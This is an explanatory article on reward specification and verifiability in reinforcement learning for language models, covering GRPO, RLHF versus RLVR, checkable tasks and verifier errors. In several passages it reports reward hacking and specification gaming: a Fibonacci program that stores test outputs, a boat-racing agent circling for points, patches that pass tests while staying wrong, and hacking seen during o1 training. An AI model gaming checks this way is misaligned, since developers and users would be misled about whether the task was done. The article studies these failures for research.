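# Reward specification and verifiability in reinforcement learning on language tasks

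## Rewards in language-model training and what makes one clean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, giving its actions a score called the reward, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Since late 2024, it has been one of the main ways developers improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. Training reinforces two answers equally if they earn the same reward, so someone has to decide, for each task, what earns a high reward and how to calculate it. This is called reward specification, and it is fairly easy for an arithmetic problem with a known result and hard for an essay. Verifiability is how reliably and easily a task's answers can be checked against a fixed standard.

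### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, from an enormous quantity of writing split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. To produce text, the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

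A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but most users want something other than prediction from it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. One remedy is to train the model further to imitate good answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers the model produces, not written answers to imitate.

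The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing answers with certain probabilities. An attempt is one complete answer or sequence of actions that the policy produces for a task. A verifier is any program, model or person that scores an attempt. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the subject, describes the training loop in three steps: sample several answers to each of several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions.

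### One update, worked through

The adjusting step is where the reward does its work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of attempts at the same question, the verifier scores each one, and a formula turns each score into a push, which the literature calls the advantage:

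push = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are correct. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets a push of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the push varies with the success rate.

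| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Push on each correct attempt | Push on each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to push | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to push |

Every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. If a correct attempt includes a mistaken step, training reinforces that step as much as the sound ones, and only averaging over many attempts distinguishes them. Most versions also limit how much one update can change a token's probability. At a common setting, a token that had a 1% probability stops being reinforced once it reaches 1.2%. Many also penalize the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

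The formula also discards the absolute level of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0. With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the pushes are again +1.73 and −0.58. Because each reward is only compared with others in its group, an update on eight bad essays still pushes the model towards the least bad one.

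In the first and last rows of the table, where all eight attempts are wrong or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean and each push is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems with every attempt correct also kept growing during training. It therefore discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch holds only mixed ones. Adding this step, the last of several changes to the system, raised the score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 42% to 50%.

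*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering discards the hardest problems along with the easiest, which tilts training towards those of middling difficulty. Researchers are still adjusting the method. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), for example, gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems. Even with these refinements, a task is useful for training only while the policy's attempts at it earn different rewards, however good its verifier is.

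### Two sources of reward: RLHF and RLVR

The update is computed the same way wherever the scores come from. Two sources have been the most common, and each has a kind of training named after it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people's preferences. The modern line of work starts with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Scoring everything a program did would have taken far too much human time, so people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a second network, the reward model, was trained to predict their choices. The reward model gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that people will prefer one clip to the other. If the difference is 1, the prediction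 is that people will prefer the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. The reward model then scored all of the program's behavior, although people had judged less than 1% of its interactions.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a language model that continued stories and summarized articles. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it to make a general assistant, InstructGPT. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations, had people rank its answers, trained a reward model on those rankings, and then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

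Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) computes the reward by checking the model's answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name and replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The team used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. According to Lambert, they nearly called the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but dropped that name because some tasks have no single true answer to match. In programming, for example, a test can confirm many different correct solutions.

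The practice is slightly older than the name. Two months before the name appeared, OpenAI had released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning for o1's performance and reported that the model solved 74% of that year's AIME problems, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, but DeepSeek published many details of its own in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers and for following the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*.

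*Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) presents RLHF and RLVR in the same notation, which makes the difference between them look small. Both adjust the policy to maximize the average score of its answers. In RLHF the score is a reward model's output, and in RLVR it is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if not. Many developers use both. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek scored reasoning problems by rule and general requests with reward models. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

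### What makes a reward clean

A clean reward matches what its designer wants, covers all of it, and continues to do both after a model has been optimized against it. It must also be easy to compute, because training uses it millions of times. No real reward fully has all of these properties, but the properties fail in different ways, so it is useful to examine them one at a time.

An accurate reward gives each good attempt a high score and each bad attempt a low one. Human judgement is often unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on the best of four texts only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewards for mathematics are much more accurate, though a checking program may still reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *DAPO* dealt with this by rewriting its problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer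 had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

A reward can measure something accurately and still leave out part of the goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top. The height reading was accurate, but a complete reward would also have required the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one.

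A reward resists gaming if it keeps matching the designer's wishes as training changes the policy. A reward may match them on the policy's early attempts but not on later ones, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that nobody had in mind when writing the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer, for example, ended up copying whole sentences from the article. One explanation they offer is that some raters used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Two rewards are called unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 paper, proves that when every possible stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently can only be unhackable if one of them is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. Unhackable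 pairs do exist for smaller sets of policies. In practice, resistance is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which policies training is likely to reach.

The time needed to score each attempt limits which verifiers a developer can use. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, which comes to about 5.3 million scores. At one minute per score, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years. A computer can compare a number with a stored answer almost instantly. Developers use reward models when people would otherwise have to score too many attempts. Ziegler and colleagues used reward models to apply at most 60,000 human judgements to two million training attempts.

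These properties can also conflict with ease of learning. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that a reward that exactly matches the true aim is often sparse, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and that designers often replace it with one that gives credit more often. In the group formula, a sparse reward on a hard task produces many groups in which every reward is zero. Partial credit would break these ties, but it would also let the policy gain reward without succeeding.

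### Checking an answer and choosing the standard

Accounts of RLVR often fail to distinguish whether a verifier can check an answer against a standard from whether that standard is the one its designer wants. The course notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* claim that the method "eliminates the proxy problem entirely", where a proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Karpathy described its rewards as "objective (non-gameable)". This is close to true for a sum with one right answer.

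It is much less true of programs. Lambert gives the example of a task to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A program that only stored those three outputs would pass. If it and a program that computes the number correctly are the two successes in a group of eight, each gets a push of +1.73, and training makes both kinds of program more likely.

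The verifier worked correctly, since both programs met the standard of passing the three tests. The mistake was using that standard to stand for "returns the right number for every n". A fourth test would catch this particular program, but not one that also stored the fourth output. Picking the test inputs at random after the program is written would defeat stored answers, but the standard might still be incomplete if the designer cares about speed, which the tests don't measure. The solution in Lambert's example that computes its answer calls itself twice at each step, so it would need about 40 billion calls for n = 50.

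An older case shows the same gap with no tests involved. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. Players earned points by hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. The game counted every point correctly, and the program scored 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

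Lambert writes in his textbook that models are robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code, and that most developers therefore don't use reward models in those domains. His own team's earlier results are more mixed. Even when a checking function supplied the reward, letting the policy move further from its starting point typically lowered its average score across a wider set of tests, and the team documented over-optimization on the prompts with constraints. OpenAI also mentioned instances of reward hacking when it released o1.

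The opposite mismatch occurs when a task has a good standard but no easy way to check it. Another of Lambert's examples asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, the economist's term for the value of the best alternative given up. Most people would accept "clear, accurate and complete" as the standard, but no short program can apply it. Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" for this sort of reason in the 2026 reference book *What is RLVR?*. A developer could quickly make the task checkable by rewarding any answer that is 100 words long and contains the phrase "next best alternative". A program could apply that rule without error, but the policy could earn the full reward with 100 words of nonsense that included the phrase.

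## Judging how far a task can be checked

Before writing a reward, a developer has to decide whether the task can support a clean one. Some tasks can't, and others need a good deal of preparation first. Three short essays from 2025 and 2026 describe what a task needs, each adding points the earlier ones left out.

### Conditions for a checkable task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the observation that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks go the other way: fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do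 it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

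Wei's evidence is the history of AI benchmarks. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the previous ten years met the first four conditions, and AI had solved most of them. This supports the claim that AI comes to solve checkable tasks. It is much weaker evidence that ease of training rises in proportion to verifiability because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed those conditions would have struggled to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare. The law is also difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If a checkable task stays unsolved, a defender can always answer that it may be impossible.

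Andrej Karpathy gives a shorter list in *Verifiability* (November 2025). For an AI to "practice" a task, he writes, the environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). The last condition covers much of Wei's list. The first two concern the attempts themselves, which Wei's conditions mostly omit but which matter because even a one-second check is of little use if each attempt takes a year.

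Karpathy expected mathematics and code to advance quickly and creative and strategic work to lag. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by 2026 he thought that everything could be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determined the order. He also stressed that models do well on whatever the labs include in training. Models can therefore make little progress on a task that meets every condition if nobody has built the training for it.

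In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel on identical, replayable copies of the environment. He used this requirement to explain why models had improved so slowly at operating websites and applications as a person would, even though it is easy to check whether an item has been ordered. A thousand agents can each work on a programming task in their own copy of the software, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of such sites, but Patel described this as slow and labor-intensive.

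Identical copies of the environment matter because the update compares attempts with each other. If one attempt had a faster website or an easier customer, its higher reward may have nothing to do with what the policy did.

Patel thought that computer use might soon be solved, once AI could build the imitations itself, and his example is already out of date. In December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* that the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A few months earlier, longer and more varied work was still harder. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the established OSWorld benchmark and 75.7% on a version that also examines the steps along the way. This progress fits Patel's account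 but doesn't establish it, since he also gave other reasons for the slow start, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

Computer use is also harder to check than Patel assumed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In about two thirds of those cases the checking program had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken.

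A clean reward must, among other things, keep working once a model has trained against it. None of the three essays requires this of a check. Wei's condition about following quality comes closest, but it doesn't mention training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be sound, use few resources and be "robust under optimization". According to the paper, robust verifiers exist today only for formal domains, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. Even running a program can fail this standard, as the Fibonacci function with three stored outputs showed.

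### Preparing a task

A developer can often make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help only partly in checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer might not be on it.

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim calls such material "privileged information", because the verifier has it and the policy doesn't. Kim argues that without the key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, since a bare number doesn't show how it was derived. With the key, a program only has to compare two numbers. Kim points out that an expert's finished proof could serve the same purpose when the answer is itself a proof. If an expert spends an hour producing a key that is then used to score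 10,000 attempts, each attempt takes about a third of a second of expert time. The key is available only during training, so the trained model has to solve new problems without one.

Developers can build some problems from their answers, which then serve as the key. For example, a developer can multiply two large prime numbers, keep them, and ask the policy to find them from the product. Other problems don't need a key. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a large collection of training environments, uses puzzles such as finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding the route may take a long search, but a program can quickly check a proposed route.

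Checking a task that changes something, such as a file or a calendar, requires a prepared starting state and finished state. *UI-Mate* (2026) automates this preparation for computer use. Each task has a fixed starting state, an example of the finished state, and a program that must score the first 0 and the second 1. Correct scores show only that these parts are consistent with each other, so a separate stage tests whether the program matches the instruction. For example, a program that required one exact title for a calendar entry might score both states correctly but still reject a valid entry with a different title.

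Even when a program does the checking, someone has to choose what counts as success. Alperen Keles, whose blog Wei recommends, doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system. The program applies its writer's judgement to every attempt, so anything the writer forgot to test is never checked.

A task that can't be fully checked may still be partly checkable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can show an answer is wrong but can't show it is right. For example, a literature review is faulty if it cites a paper that doesn't exist, but it may still be bad even if all the papers it cites are real.

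Preparation can't help much where people disagree about what is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no verifier with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate on such tasks. If 70% of lawyers approve of a paragraph and 30% don't, either verdict contradicts some of them.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's judgement a program or a written list of criteria can capture. They collected real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted, and tried to predict them with programs alone, with programs and written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the texts and decisions. In peer review and creative writing, the written criteria missed 34–39% of what could be predicted. In mathematics and programming, they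 missed between 8% and 28%, depending on the task. On a mathematics question site, checks of correctness ranked an accepted answer above one that wasn't accepted at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correctness checks can still be useful, since several answers may be correct and the person asking may simply prefer the clearest. But a correctness reward leaves out much of what makes people choose an answer, even in mathematics.

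### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's law applies to tasks that are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth argued that tasks are not generally easier to check than to do. He traced the assumption that they are to P versus NP, a question in computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most experts believe that some of them are hard to solve. Wentworth objected that this concerns only problems already selected for being easy to check.

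His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, replied that the example depends on awkward cases. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, it would be very hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but they can ask for a taller one. Someone who receives a program that might not halt can send it back and ask for a simpler one. He added that reviewing a paper is usually easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

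Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Checking is hard when the check must hold for every possible input, or when someone is trying to get past it. He thought secure software was easier to write than to verify. Christiano granted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder, but said that once someone points out a security flaw, it is usually easy to confirm. Another commenter objected that confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none are left.

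Several commenters thought the post had left out the evidence that can accompany an answer. For example, given only a number, the known way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two large primes is to find them, which can be extremely slow. If the answer must include the factors, a computer can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. A developer can often make an answer easier to check by asking the policy to include its working, its sources or a formal proof.

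Both sides of the dispute apply to training. A developer can follow Christiano's advice by giving no reward to anything the verifier can't confirm, though this means rejecting some good answers. Wentworth's worry about adversaries applies even if the policy doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever passes the check more common. Wentworth later added in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that buyers often miss a product's faults because they don't know what to look for. A person grading an answer can miss its faults for the same reason.

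*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that judging is easier than writing, even in creative work. Anyone who can judge a story could in principle produce a good one by generating candidates and testing each, so writing is harder because it requires this search. But the judgement is only approximate, so picking highly rated stories raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any particular one is good.

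Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models are better at checking answers than at producing them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and found that each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This comparison favors checking, because a model that called every step correct would match its own writing score, and one that guessed at random would be right half the time. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems didn't make it correspondingly better at checking its own answers, while training it to check did improve its solving. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which one model was no better at checking than at answering. Checking a fact without a source to consult takes much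 the same knowledge as recalling it.

The premise is therefore safest where the verifier has something the policy lacks, such as an answer key, a source or the ability to run a program. Otherwise, a developer has to measure how well the verifier does on the task.

### Five tasks rated

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies similar conditions to the whole US economy. Language models reviewed 17,951 work tasks, set aside those that need a body, and scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. Verification averaged 5.2, and only the dimension for how much a task varies from one instance to the next averaged lower.

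Their index averages the eight scores, so high scores on some dimensions can offset a disqualifying score on another. A task with 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification would get 87.5 out of 100, higher than the average for any occupation they rated. Such tasks are probably rare, since the scores tend to rise and fall together, but a developer choosing a single task needs to know which condition it fails.

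The table rates five tasks and does not average the ratings. The mathematics problem has a whole-number answer stored in a key. The bug fix comes with a copy of the software and tests that run in seconds. The literature review draws on a saved collection of papers. The legal brief argues one side of a pending appeal, and the strategy covers three years for a real company. The ratings are judgements and would change if the tasks were set up differently.

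| Condition | Mathematics problem | Bug fix | Literature review | Legal brief | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good (Wei) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Check takes seconds (Wei) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Many checks at once (Wei) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Check follows quality closely (Wei) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Answers are easy to rank (Wei) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
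| Task can restart (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Many cheap attempts (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Automatic score (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Identical copies in parallel (Patel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Check survives training (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*) | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

The mathematics problem fails only on ranking, because its answers are either right or wrong. This does little harm, because many such results can be averaged, as Wei suggests, and the group formula already works with rewards of 0 and 1. The ratings assume that the developer wants the right number. If the developer wants sound reasoning, the answer key is a poor check, since faulty reasoning can also reach the right number by luck.

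The bug fix meets every condition about practice, but the check itself is weaker. The tests may pass even when the code has another fault or the repair is clumsy. In Spangher and colleagues' data, the best automatic predictors of whether a project accepted a change included both whether the tests passed and a written criterion that the change should serve a single purpose and be easy to review.

The literature review is hard to check mainly because checking it takes so long. The policy can write thousands of reviews from the same saved papers, and a program can confirm that each citation exists. But someone has to read a good part of the collection to judge whether a review represents the papers fairly or leaves out an important one. Experts would also disagree about some of these judgments.

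The legal brief fails in different ways depending on what the developer rewards. The policy can generate many drafts, but the court will rule on only one, months later, and the ruling will depend on the facts and the judges as well as the writing. The group formula also can't use a single ruling, because there are no other rewards to compare it with. The developer could instead have lawyers grade the drafts, which would allow parallel attempts. But the reward would then measure what those lawyers like, and each draft would take them much longer than a few seconds to grade.

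The business strategy fails every condition, starting with the requirement that the task can be restarted. Trying eight strategies one after another would take 24 years, and market conditions would be different for each. If eight companies each tried one at the same time, the results would depend as much on the companies as on the strategies. A simulated market could be restarted in seconds and run in thousands of copies, but it would reward whatever succeeds in the simulation, and nobody could tell how closely that matched the real market without waiting for real results.

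## Scoring answers with programs, tests and proof checkers

Of the five tasks in the table, the mathematics problem and the bug fix come closest to meeting every condition, and a program can score both. The program can compare the final answer with a stored one, run submitted code on test inputs, or check each step of a formal proof. Each check is stricter than the last. Matching examines only the final answer, tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and a proof covers every case its theorem describes.

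### Matching the final answer

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described a simple form of answer matching. The training data included 26,000 mathematics questions, whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The model received one reward for a matching answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to tell whether they are correct.

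R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME after training with these two rewards alone, and 86.7% when its most common answer out of 16 was scored. The 77.9% figure comes from a revised version of the paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, gives 71.0%. The result was striking in early 2025, though leading models have since moved well beyond competition problems.

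A matching program first has to find the answer. Developers usually tell the policy to put it in a marked box, but the program can still extract the wrong text. Sample code from walkinglabs stops reading a box at the first closing brace, so it cuts off LaTeX fractions, which contain their own braces, after the numerator. It also reads the first box, which may hold an intermediate result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that answer extraction alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 percentage points.

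Rewarding the format makes answers easier to find, but it can't replace a reward for correct answers. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* reports a small experiment in which training on format alone raised a model's use of the required format from 44% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. When a developer adds the two rewards together, as DeepSeek did, the format reward has no effect once every attempt earns it, because the group formula subtracts any reward that all the attempts share.

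The program then has to decide whether the answer equals the stored one, even if it looks different, as 0.5 and 1/2 do. Xin (2026) tested this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting 4,990 stored answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half the cases. Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. With the library's default settings, 93% came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages don't show how often the matchers would make mistakes in training.

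Studies of real model answers also find that checkers reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of "f(x)=2x", which a matcher can reject because the stored answer has extra spaces. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is ten whole numbers, and checkers disagreed about an attempt that gave the right numbers in two boxes. Answers to less structured questions are even harder to check. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), three matchers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers to such questions, although nearly all the answers they accepted were correct.

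A matcher can also be too lenient. One of the four in Xin's study treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It correctly rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000, but it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. The tolerance would affect a problem that asks for an exact count in the tens of thousands, but not AIME, where no answer is above 999.

A flaw in the stored answer can lower the score of a correct response. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a matcher for facts taken from military press releases about Afghanistan. The matcher gives 0 to text that isn't in the required data format, and otherwise gives the share of fields that match. In 197 of the 4,822 records, the stored answer spelled the province of Paktia as "Paktya", so a perfect five-field answer with the normal spelling would score only 0.8. The fix was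 a list of alternative spellings that the matcher treats as the same.

None of these repairs can show how the policy reached its answer. If the policy guesses on questions with four options, two of eight attempts will be right on average, and each will get the same +1.73 as a correct attempt with sound reasoning. Over many questions, training favors methods that are right more often than guessing, but these can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which models were supposed to find a rule that explained some labeled examples. The checker compared only the labels, and one trained model listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

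Developers can have another model score each step of the reasoning, but that model also makes errors. In one study in the survey, a policy trained against a step scorer lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers, which suggests that the scorer had partly rewarded the wording.

### Running the code

Matching against a reference answer doesn't work for code, because many different programs can solve the same problem. The verifier instead runs the program on chosen inputs and checks what it does. These checks are called unit tests when they cover a small piece of code, such as one function.

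Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle number once the list is sorted, or the average of the middle two if the length is even. A developer writes three tests. One attempted solution takes the middle of the list without sorting it first.

| Input | Correct median | Result without sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
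| 3, 1, 2 (added test) | 2 | 1 |

The faulty program passes the three original tests because their lists are already in order. The fourth test catches the fault. Measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, wouldn't have revealed it, because the fault is a missing line and the original tests already run every line the program has, for both odd and even lengths.

The developer also has to decide what to give a program that passes only some of the tests. Lambert describes both common choices: a reward of 1 only if every test passes, or partial credit for the share that pass. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two sort the list, four don't, and two crash on every input. The group formula then gives these pushes:

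| Reward | Sorts the list (2) | Doesn't sort (4) | Crashes (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, all must pass | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Four tests, all must pass | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Four tests, share passed | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |

With three tests, training reinforces the faulty program as strongly as the correct one. Adding the fourth test makes training discourage the faulty program if a program must pass every test to earn credit. With partial credit, the faulty program passes three tests out of four and is still reinforced. If no attempt had sorted the list, partial credit would still favor programs that run over programs that crash, while requiring every test to pass would give every attempt 0.

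Even with the fourth test, a program might pass by sorting the caller's own list, which gives the right median but reorders data that other parts of the software rely on. Catching this would take a test that checks the list afterwards, and the developer would have to decide whether the change counts as a fault.

One way to improve tests is to try them on programs already known to be right or wrong. DeepSeek did this for about 7,600 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests. A model wrote programs to generate inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then removed the cases that correct submissions failed and selected cases that exposed flaws in incorrect ones. If the task were to find the median of a list, for example, a submission that forgot to sort would fail on some unsorted lists, so DeepSeek would keep one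 of those as a test.

Developers usually keep the tests hidden from the policy, so that it can't write a program to fit them. But hidden tests can still miss errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave the HumanEval programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%. In another study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect patches (proposed changes to code) that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The attacker found such a patch for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

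Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. Having a model write the tests doesn't necessarily help. In the study with the attacker, 62% of the tests a language model wrote for repairs were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

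### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified scores a patch by running tests, but in an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change into a project.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the automatic grader.

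Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the automatic one, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

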